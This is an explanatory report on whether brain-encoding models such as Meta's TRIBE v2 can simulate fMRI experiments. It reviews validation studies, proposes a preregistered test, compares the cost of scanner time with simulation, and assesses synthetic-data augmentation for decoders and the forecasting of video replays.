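Most stimuli that activate one visual area also activate its neighbors, so it is harder to predict which images will activate one area and not another. *In silico discovery of representational relationships across visual cortex* (Gifford, Jastrzębowska and colleagues, 2025) searched for such images among the 73,000 photographs of the Natural Scenes Dataset.

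The researchers searched for four sets of 25 images that would affect V1, an early visual area, and V4, an intermediate one, in different ways. One set would raise the average response in both areas, one would lower it in both, and the other two would raise it in one area while lowering it in the other. The search suggested that fine texture, such as dense vegetation, would activate V1 but not V4, and that objects on plain backgrounds, such as a plane in the sky, would activate V4 but not V1.

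Six new people viewed the images. Each of the four sets makes one prediction for V1 and one for V4, and seven of these eight predictions held. The exception was the set meant to lower V1 and raise V4, which did not significantly raise V4. A result counted only if it was significant separately in at least four of the six people. If each person had a 5 percent chance of a false positive, four or more would occur together less than once in 10,000 experiments. (A correction published in November 2025, *Publisher Correction*, moved misplaced data points in the figure that shows these results.)

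Gifford and colleagues also simulated the face, body and place areas, but they scanned people only to test the predictions for V1 and V4. These people were not in the training data, but the photographs they saw came from the same collection. The model for each original participant had been trained on only about 9,000 of the 73,000 photographs, so most of its predictions were for images it had not seen.

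A second search compared the pattern of responses within each area instead of the average. V1 and V4 had similar predicted patterns for sets of photographs in which only some had sky in the upper half, because a plain upper half reduces activity in the parts of both areas that respond to that half. The scans confirmed that these images made the two areas' patterns more alike. TRIBE v2 would probably have missed this because it averages its video features over the whole image, whereas Gifford and colleagues' models learn a separate region of the image for each voxel.

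In *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories* (2024), Antonello, Singh and colleagues tried to use stories to tell brain regions apart. They had fitted encoding models to 20 hours of scans from each of three people listening to stories. For a given voxel, they found the short phrases that the models predicted would produce the strongest response, and had a language model summarize them in a few words, such as "food preparation". A language model then wrote new stories in which each paragraph focused on one of these summaries, and the same three people read them in the scanner.

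Of 51 voxels tested, 41 responded more strongly to the paragraph written for them than to the others. The average increase was about 0.2 standard deviations, compared with an estimated maximum of 0.4 to 0.7 for most voxels. Because the stories were based on the verbal summaries, the result supports the summaries as well as the models. This partly answers the complaint that such models predict without explaining.

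Summaries for whole regions were less specific. The parahippocampal place area and two other regions that respond to places each responded to the paragraphs written for the other two. The team then searched for a separate topic for each region that would activate it but not the others, and scanned one participant again. Place names worked for one of the other two regions, and unappetizing foods worked for the parahippocampal place area. The third topic, spatial positions and directions, activated all three regions.

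Few neuroscientists would have predicted the result for unappetizing foods, so it is a good example of what simulation can contribute. But it comes from one person's brain and needs repeating. In the frontal lobe, the same method suggested small regions that respond to descriptions of someone being recognized or noticed, and to mentions of times and measurements. Follow-up scans of two people supported many of these predictions.

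### How far these successes reach

| Study | New people | New stimuli | Outcome in the scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratan Murty and colleagues | One of four, held out in turn | Held-out photographs from the same set | Correlation of 0.82; top-ranked images not scanned |
| Gu and colleagues | Six | Synthetic images; photographs came from the training collection | Stronger response in all three target regions |
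| Tuckute and colleagues | Three, then four | Yes | Higher and lower responses, as predicted |
| Antonello and colleagues | No | Yes | 41 of 51 voxels; two of three place regions separated |
| Gifford and colleagues | Six | No, from the training collection | Seven of eight average responses, and both predictions about patterns |

These studies are good evidence that simulated experiments can work, and their failures are informative too. But the stimuli in each study were similar to the model's training data. Models trained on photographs were used to select photographs or generate realistic images, and a model trained on six-word sentences was used to select other six-word sentences. The simulated localizers for TRIBE v2 differ more from its training data, because the model was trained on films and podcasts and the localizers use isolated pictures and synthetic speech.

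Gifford and colleagues tested their models on a smaller step, using scans of the same eight people looking at artificial images. The share of explainable variance that the models captured fell from 78 to 61 percent in V1 and from 53 to 39 percent in V4. That is a loss of about a quarter, even though the scanner and the visual areas were also the same. Nobody knows the corresponding loss for TRIBE v2.

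Simulations seem to be more reliable where the model predicts brain activity well. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, the selected images had larger effects in the people and regions for which the model was more accurate. Antonello and colleagues also found that their summaries worked better where the model predicted well. A low prediction score in a region is therefore a reason not to trust simulations of it. TRIBE v2's simulations should be more trustworthy in the visual, auditory and language areas than in the regions beneath the cortex.

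Tuckute, Gifford and their colleagues located the language network or the visual areas separately in each new participant. A test of TRIBE v2 that used only fixed points on the average brain could fail because a participant's face area is somewhere else, even if the model correctly predicts what activates that area.

### TRIBE v2 has not had such a test

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have scanned people to test a new prediction from TRIBE v2. d'Ascoli and colleagues compared their simulations with existing scans, as did *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?*, the study of bubble and surface charts. *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* came closest to testing a new prediction. But viewers can replay a scene for many reasons, so its negative result is weak evidence that the predicted brain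 responses were wrong.

Bladon and Bent have produced predictions that a laboratory could already test. TRIBE v2 predicts that the image they optimized for the visual area V3 will activate V4 more strongly (0.251) than V3 itself (0.179). It also predicts that their streaked image will activate the motion area MT more than twice as strongly as their face-like image does. Confirming predictions about such strange images would be impressive, but a failure would be hard to interpret because the model could be wrong about them and still be reliable for ordinary films.

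As a cheaper first step, researchers could run Gifford and colleagues' images through TRIBE v2 and record the predicted responses in V1 and V4 before comparing them with the published results from the six participants. The Brain Encoding Response Generator toolkit already includes both TRIBE v2 and Gifford and colleagues' own models. The results are already known, but the comparison would still test TRIBE v2 on a question its developers did not choose.

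### How to set up a decisive test

The most useful prediction is one that a simpler method would get wrong. If TRIBE v2 predicts that a clip full of faces activates the face area, a scan will almost certainly confirm it. Ratan Murty and colleagues' comparison with experts suggests testing predictions within a category instead. For example, all the clips might show one person talking, and the model would have to predict which clips activate the face area most.

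Researchers could start with a large collection of short film clips that TRIBE v2 has never processed. For each clip, they would compute predictions from TRIBE v2 and from a simpler model, such as the linear model that d'Ascoli and colleagues trained on the same features. They would then choose clips for which the two predictions differ, half with a high prediction from TRIBE v2 and half with a low one. The two halves should match in face size, loudness, movement and number of words, because any of these could produce a difference by itself. Experts could also rank the clips before anyone is scanned.

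The team would next register the prediction in a public archive that records the date. The entry should include the clips, the exact model version, the predicted responses and, most importantly, which result would count as a failure. It should also specify the details that have caused trouble in earlier simulations: whether silent clips have a soundtrack, how the analysis handles the five-second shift, and how it computes the contrast.

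The team would scan new people only after that. A short localizer at the start would find each participant's face area and show whether the session worked. If the localizer shows a stronger response to faces than to places in that area but the registered difference doesn't appear, the model was probably wrong. If neither appears, the scans were too poor to judge the model. Participants should watch the clips without doing a task, since TRIBE v2 has no input for one. Whoever analyzes the scans should not know which clips had the high predictions.

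Such a test need not be large. Suppose that in one person, predicted and measured responses to single clips correlate at only r = 0.1. If the chosen clips lie two standard deviations above and below the average prediction, the expected difference in the measured response is

0.1 × (2 − (−2)) = 0.4 standard deviations

With n clips in each half, the standard error of the difference is about √(2/n). For a difference of 0.4 to be three times its standard error, n has to be 2 × (3/0.4)² ≈ 113. At ten seconds per clip, including a pause, the 226 clips take 38 minutes. If the effect is the same in everyone, there is a 99 percent chance that at least four of six participants would show a significant result, which is the standard Gifford and colleagues used.

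The main uncertainty is the correlation, r. Matching the clips for loudness, movement and face size removes much of what makes responses easy to predict, so r could be well below 0.1. At r = 0.05, the test needs four times as many clips, or about two and a half hours per person. A pilot with one or two people would give a rough estimate of r, but their data would have to be left out of the final analysis.

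If the clips for which TRIBE v2 predicts a stronger response do produce one, and the rival model predicted the reverse, the result would be good evidence that the larger model captures something the simpler one doesn't, but only for one region and one kind of film. To estimate how often TRIBE v2 is right in general, researchers would have to draw many contrasts at random from a list of experiments the model can simulate, register all the predictions and report every outcome. If 15 of 20 predictions were correct, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate would still be wide, from about 51 to 91 percent.

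Scanning people for 20 experiments is expensive, but laboratories regularly finish new fMRI studies. A team that has collected but not yet analyzed its data could give its stimuli to an outside group, which would run TRIBE v2 and register the predictions before seeing any results. This test would be nearly as strict as a dedicated experiment and would need no extra scanning.

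## Whether simulation could replace scanning time

Researchers could use a model such as TRIBE v2 to replace a study, choose which studies to run, enlarge a small dataset, or forecast what people will do. Each use would save expensive scanning time, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### What scanning costs

University imaging centers publish their prices for scanner time. The Martinos Center in Boston charged its own federally funded researchers $695 an hour in the year to September 2026, and researchers from other universities $1,001. Baylor College of Medicine's *Pricing Sheet Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) starts at $580 an hour and falls in steps to $415 for the heaviest users. UMass Chan Medical School's *Service Rates* lists $625 for the scanner alone and $920 with a nurse and a technologist. In the University of Vermont's *MRI Core Lab 2026 Imaging Rates* (2025),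 studies funded by the National Institutes of Health pay $700 for up to 90 minutes, including setup and cleanup. Brigham Young University subsidizes its scanner and charges $200 an hour, according to its *Facility Usage Pricing*.

A study with 20 participants, as in Walden and colleagues' chart study, would need 30 hours if each participant took up a 90-minute booking.

| Imaging center | Price for its own academic users | Cost of 20 bookings |
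|---|---|---|
| BYU | $200 an hour | $6,000 |
| University of Vermont | $700 per booking | $14,000 |
| Baylor College of Medicine | $580 an hour, $530 above 20 hours | $15,900 to $16,900 |
| UMass Chan Medical School | $625 an hour | $18,750 |
| Martinos Center | $695 an hour | $20,850 |

The range for Baylor depends on whether the discount also covers the first 20 hours. In Toronto, the Rotman Research Institute's *MRI Fee Schedule* lists a rate of $450 an hour for academic projects, which includes use of the equipment for showing pictures and recording responses.

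The full cost is higher than the scanner bill because researchers also pay the participants and the staff who run and analyze the scans. Some bookings also produce no usable data. Three pilot sessions and two replacements for people who moved too much would raise the scanner bill by a quarter. According to Washington University's *MRI Facility*, users there also pay for test scans before a study begins, and prices will probably rise by about 5 percent a year.

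### What a simulation costs

In *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?*, simulating one experiment with 120 chart images took about an hour on a single V100, a graphics processor released in 2017. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, simulating the two chart experiments costs about $6. Scanning 20 people costs between 1,000 and 3,500 times as much.

The saving in machine time is much smaller. Each chart became a three-second clip, so the processor took an hour to process six minutes of video. The YouTube study reports 6 to 13 minutes of processing for each 60-second clip, while scanning 20 people one after another as they watch the same clip takes 20 minutes. But many processors can run at once, and simulation doesn't require recruiting participants or booking a scanner.

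These figures also leave out the scans used to train and test the model. At $600 an hour, the 452 hours of training recordings would have cost about $270,000, and the 666 hours of test recordings another $400,000. Meta used recordings that other laboratories had already made and shared.

### Replacing a study

A simulation can replace a study only if researchers can act on its result without scanning anyone. In the chart experiments, TRIBE v2 predicted the right direction in 11 of 14 regions, but nobody could have identified the three errors without the original scans. The wrong prediction for the left superior parietal region was 0.038 (95 percent confidence interval 0.031 to 0.047), and the correct prediction for the left fusiform region was 0.019 (0.011 to 0.027), so a researcher who had only the simulation would have trusted the wrong result more.

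Many studies begin with a functional localizer, a scan that researchers use to find the face area in each participant. One localizer, FaceBody, takes half an hour, or about $300 per person at $600 an hour, so scanning 20 people costs $6,000. TRIBE v2 predicts the same location for everyone, and a published atlas already gives an average location for free. Fine-tuning might move the predicted region closer to the right place in a given person, but it also requires scans of that person, and d'Ascoli and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models on films and stories, not on localizers.

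Replacing scanning time with simulation makes the most sense when nobody needs a new finding. For example, students at a university without a scanner could run a simulated face localizer to learn how a contrast works.

### Screening designs before a scan

Screening requires less of the model than replacing scans would, because researchers still scan people afterward. d'Ascoli and colleagues argue that TRIBE v2 could readily be used to pilot studies that use films and stories, since it predicts a group's average response better than individual responses. Nasirzadeh Orang and While suggest it as a cheap way to screen chart designs.

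How much scanning time screening saves depends on the model's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of real effects that the model predicts. Specificity is the share of designs without an effect for which it predicts none.

Suppose a laboratory has 20 possible designs, 5 of which would show a real effect, and it scans people only for the designs in which TRIBE v2 predicts an effect. With a sensitivity of 80 percent, the model predicts 4 of the 5 real effects. With a specificity of 80 percent, it also predicts an effect for 3 of the other 15 designs. The laboratory therefore runs 7 studies and finds 4 real effects, assuming that the scans always give the right answer. If sensitivity is only 40 percent and specificity is unchanged, the laboratory runs 5 studies, finds 2 real effects and misses 3.

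| Approach | Studies run | Real effects found | Real effects missed | Cost of studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan for every design | 20 | 5 | 0 | $360,000 |
| Screen with 80% sensitivity | 7 | 4 | 1 | $126,000 |
| Screen with 40% sensitivity | 5 | 2 | 3 | $90,000 |
| Pick five designs at random | 5 | 1.25 on average | 3.75 on average | $90,000 |

Even the weaker screen beats picking designs at random. It would become useless at a sensitivity of 20 percent, because the model would then predict an effect equally often whether or not there was one. Whether it is worth using depends on the laboratory's aim. If the laboratory needs only one or two designs that work, missing three others does little harm. If the 20 designs test 20 predictions of a theory, missing three of the five real effects could make a good theory seem poorly supported.

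Nobody knows TRIBE v2's sensitivity or specificity for effects that researchers have not yet measured. The 11 matches out of 14 are regions within just two experiments, and guessing would get half the directions right, so they don't establish a sensitivity of 79 percent. The chart comparison also doesn't measure specificity. To measure it, researchers would have to run the model on designs that make no difference in people, with enough scans of people to be confident that there is none.

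The rates must also vary with the kind of experiment. Sensitivity is probably close to zero for designs that depend on visual position, which TRIBE v2 mostly loses. A laboratory that trusted the screen would stop scanning such designs and would never discover the effects it was missing. To guard against this, it could also run a few of the rejected designs, chosen at random. In the example with 40 percent sensitivity, 3 of the 15 rejected designs have real effects, so running three has about an even chance of catching at least one. That is weak protection for a single laboratory, but pooled results from many laboratories would give a good estimate of how often the model misses real effects.

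Researchers also use pilot scans to decide how many people a study needs, and here TRIBE v2 can't help much. The number depends on how much an effect varies between people. For an 80 percent chance of a significant result, it is approximately

n = 7.84 × (σ/δ)²

where δ is the average effect and σ its standard deviation between people. With δ = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, the study needs about 31 people. With σ = 0.4, it needs about 125. TRIBE v2 predicts a single response, so its output would be the same in both cases.

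Researchers can use the model for some preparation with little risk, even if it is often wrong, because the results will still come from real scans. They can test their analysis code on predicted scans before the first participant arrives, or recheck a photograph whose predicted response is far from those of the others in its category.

### Adding synthetic scans to a small dataset

The best evidence that simulation could save scanning time comes from research on decoding which picture a person saw. A decoder usually has to learn from scans of each person viewing thousands of pictures. *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation* (June 2026), by Yohann Benchetrit and other Meta researchers, tested whether predicted scans could replace some of the real ones.

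Researchers used TRIBE v2 to predict a participant's responses to photographs the participant had not seen, added these synthetic responses to the participant's real scans, and trained a decoder on the mixture. They tested the decoder on real scans alone. An answer counted as correct if the right picture was among the decoder's ten best matches, out of 1,000 pictures from the Natural Scenes Dataset or 112 from BOLD5000, a smaller dataset of the same kind. Random guessing would succeed 1 percent of the time on the first and about 9 percent on the second. Each test used four people.

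| | Natural Scenes Dataset | BOLD5000 |
|---|---|---|
| Real scans in the full training set, per person | 10 hours | 13.3 hours |
| Real scans a linear decoder needed to match full performance, with synthetic data added | 7 hours | 4 hours |
| The same for a neural-network decoder | 9 hours | 12 hours |
| Linear decoder trained on synthetic data alone | At chance | Slightly above chance |
| Neural-network decoder trained on synthetic data alone | Above chance | Above chance |

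At $600 an hour, the scanning time saved with the linear decoder is worth about $1,800 per person on the first dataset and $5,600 on the second. The neural network saved only about an hour on either dataset. Benchetrit and colleagues suggest that it gained less because it already performed well on real scans alone. Laboratories that want the most accurate decoder can therefore expect the smaller saving.

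The ten hours for the Natural Scenes Dataset are also only part of the scanning time. Participants saw each of the 9,000 training pictures three times, which took about 30 hours, but the team kept only one randomly chosen response per picture to avoid an imbalance with TRIBE v2, which gives only one prediction per picture. A laboratory could average all three responses to reduce the noise, and synthetic data might then add less.

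### Why the synthetic data helped, and why too much hurt

Extra training examples can improve a decoder even if they contain no useful information, for example by stopping it from fitting the noise in a small dataset. The team checked for this with two controls. When they replaced the synthetic responses with random noise, the decoders did worse. They also shuffled the synthetic responses among the pictures, so that each one still looked like a brain response but belonged to the wrong picture. Both kinds of decoder did better with the correct pairing than with the shuffled one in all eight people. With four synthetic responses for every real one, the advantage was 2.3 percentage points for the linear decoder and 3.5 for the neural network on the Natural Scenes Dataset, and 7.1 and 10.9 points on BOLD5000.

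The predictions therefore contained information about the pictures. This is also good evidence that TRIBE v2 can transfer from films to photographs, because neither dataset was part of its training. The gain was about the same whether the team turned each photograph into the standard three-second still, a five-second clip or a slow pan across the picture.

Adding more synthetic data eventually stopped helping and then began to hurt. The linear decoder did best with about eight synthetic responses per real one on the Natural Scenes Dataset and with four to eight on BOLD5000. The neural network's accuracy leveled off or started to fall at around four. TRIBE v2 predicts the responses of an average brain, so a decoder trained mostly on its predictions becomes less suited to the person whose scans it decodes. An analysis of the linear decoder's errors fits this explanation. When real scans were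 scarce, moderate amounts of synthetic data brought the decoder's average guess closer to the right picture, but with 16 synthetic responses per real one the errors grew again. When the decoder already had 90 percent of the real scans, even small amounts of synthetic data could make it worse.

The best mixture differed between datasets and decoders, and the team identified it by comparing 48 mixtures on the test scans. A laboratory starting with four hours of scans would have to choose the mixture using its own data, and would probably save somewhat less scanning time.

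Comparing synthetic scans with real scans of other people would also be useful. MindEye2, a decoder from 2024, first trains on other participants' scans and can then reconstruct pictures with only an hour of scans from a new person. Benchetrit and colleagues mention combining the two approaches as future work, but do not test which one saves more scanning time.

Synthetic data also improved a decoder that draws the picture instead of picking it from a list, even when all ten hours of real scans were used. Adding one synthetic response per real one raised the correlation between the pixels of the drawn and original pictures from 0.055 to 0.145. Doubling the amount of synthetic data removed part of that gain.

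### Simulated participants are not extra participants

Synthetic data is fairly safe for training a decoder because researchers can test the decoder on real scans. Using it to make an ordinary study look larger would be a mistake. Suppose ten people show an average difference of 0.10 between two conditions, with a standard deviation of 0.30. The t-value is 0.10/(0.30/√10) ≈ 1.05, far from significant. Adding ten simulated participants, all with a predicted difference of 0.10, leaves the average unchanged but lowers the standard deviation to 0.21. The t-value rises to 0.10/(0.21/√20) ≈ 2.2, which is just significant, even though the simulated participants add no information about how people vary.

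Simulation can legitimately increase a study's statistical power by helping researchers choose where to look. A study that tests all 360 parcels has to use a much stricter significance threshold than one that tests a single parcel chosen in advance. With the simplest correction for multiple tests, it needs almost three times as many people to detect the same effect. Researchers could therefore run a much smaller study if they used TRIBE v2 to choose the right parcel, but they would miss the effect if the model's prediction was wrong. For well-known effects, they can usually choose the parcel from an earlier study, so the model would help mainly with new effects, for which its reliability is unknown.

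### Forecasting what people will do

Researchers have used measured brain activity to forecast which songs will become popular and which crowdfunding projects will succeed. If predicted brain activity worked as well, a company could test a video without scanning anyone. In July 2026, Sahu and Pandey tested a version of this idea in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*.

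Their result applies to TRIBE v2, because they ran the file Meta released under that name. They describe their model as the winner of the 2025 Algonauts contest, but that would be TRIBE v1.

The strength of the predicted response had an average correlation of only 0.058 with replays across the 48 videos after correction for position, which is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.23). Sahu and Pandey measured strength as the root mean square over all vertices, which is high when many vertices are far above or below their average. The loudness of the soundtrack, which takes almost no computation to measure, had a similar correlation of 0.040.

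Looking at particular brain networks did not help, nor did averaging the response in regions linked to value and reward. The overall strength of the predicted response also did not identify the videos with the most views or likes, although this was a weak test because all 48 videos were already popular.

In one analysis, Sahu and Pandey trained a program to predict replays from the full pattern of predicted brain activity. On videos left out of training, its predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with actual replays, but so did the average replay curve of the other videos, which used no brain predictions. The program had learned the typical shape of a replay graph. After a stricter correction for time, its predictions matched a video's own graph no better than the graphs of other videos (0.14 against 0.15). Any model of this kind that is advertised as a predictor of engagement should have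 to pass the same check.

The study is large enough to rule out a correlation above roughly 0.14, which would account for about 2 percent of the variation in replays, but not a smaller one. The replay graphs are consistent enough for a perfect predictor to reach a correlation of about 0.9, so noise in them doesn't explain the low correlation.

This result does not settle whether forecasting works in general. Most earlier successes were in predicting which song or project would do well, not which moment within it. They also relied heavily on the nucleus accumbens, a reward region beneath the cortex that the released model doesn't cover. Nobody scanned viewers of these 48 videos, and real brain activity might not have predicted the replays either. Still, there is no evidence that TRIBE v2 can forecast behavior, so this is the least supported of the proposed uses.

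### What still needs people

A surgeon removing a tumor near the language areas needs a map of that patient's brain, because an average map could be dangerously wrong. Studies of children, aging and disease also need scans, because TRIBE v2 was trained only on data from healthy adults. According to IBM Think, Jean-Rémi King of Meta hopes such models will lead to earlier diagnosis of brain disorders and less dependence on expensive imaging machines. The present model cannot do this, and training one to do it would require scans of many patients.

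More scans may not be enough if they come from laboratories that work in different ways. In The Transmitter's *AI can't solve the brain without data that fit together*, a former director of the International Neuroinformatics Coordinating Facility, which promotes shared data standards, argues that models trained on such data often fail in a new laboratory or under new conditions. He cites an attempt to classify types of neurons from recordings, in which accuracy rose from 48 to 81 percent once researchers accounted for how each laboratory had made its measurements. He expects models of behavior, development and disease to require data that laboratories have planned together from the start.

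Tasks and decisions are another gap, and Meta is paying for scans to fill it. Rothschild Hospital Foundation's *The Digital Brain Project* (2026) announces grants of up to $500,000 for each of nine research teams, which will record people as they play games, solve problems and make decisions. The project's budget has grown to $15 million, and the recordings will be public. Some of the work still concerns perception. Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Grant from Meta for the Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes plans to use 7-tesla scanners to improve models of vision, in collaboration with Western University and the University of Glasgow.

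The people who build these models don't expect them to replace scanning. King and others told IBM Think that any prediction for a new stimulus or person still requires experimental testing. Takuya Ito of IBM Research, who was not involved in TRIBE v2, considers the cost and difficulty of brain measurements a central constraint on the field. He sees the models as a faster way to produce hypotheses, which researchers would then verify in the laboratory. Other neuroscientists doubt that the models will explain much about the brain, but The Transmitter reports that several teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in the approach.

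For now, the approach is increasing the demand for scanning. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to collect about 14,000 hours of recordings from roughly 100 people over five years, using 7-tesla fMRI and magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. That is about 140 hours per person and 31 times the total used to train TRIBE v2. Private donors are funding the project, and questions remain about whether it is feasible and how useful the resulting model will be. At the Martinos Center's internal price, which is the same for both kinds of recording, the scanner time alone would cost $9.7 million. The recordings will be valuable in themselves, but the model would have to replace more than 460 studies of 30 hours each to save scanner time overall.
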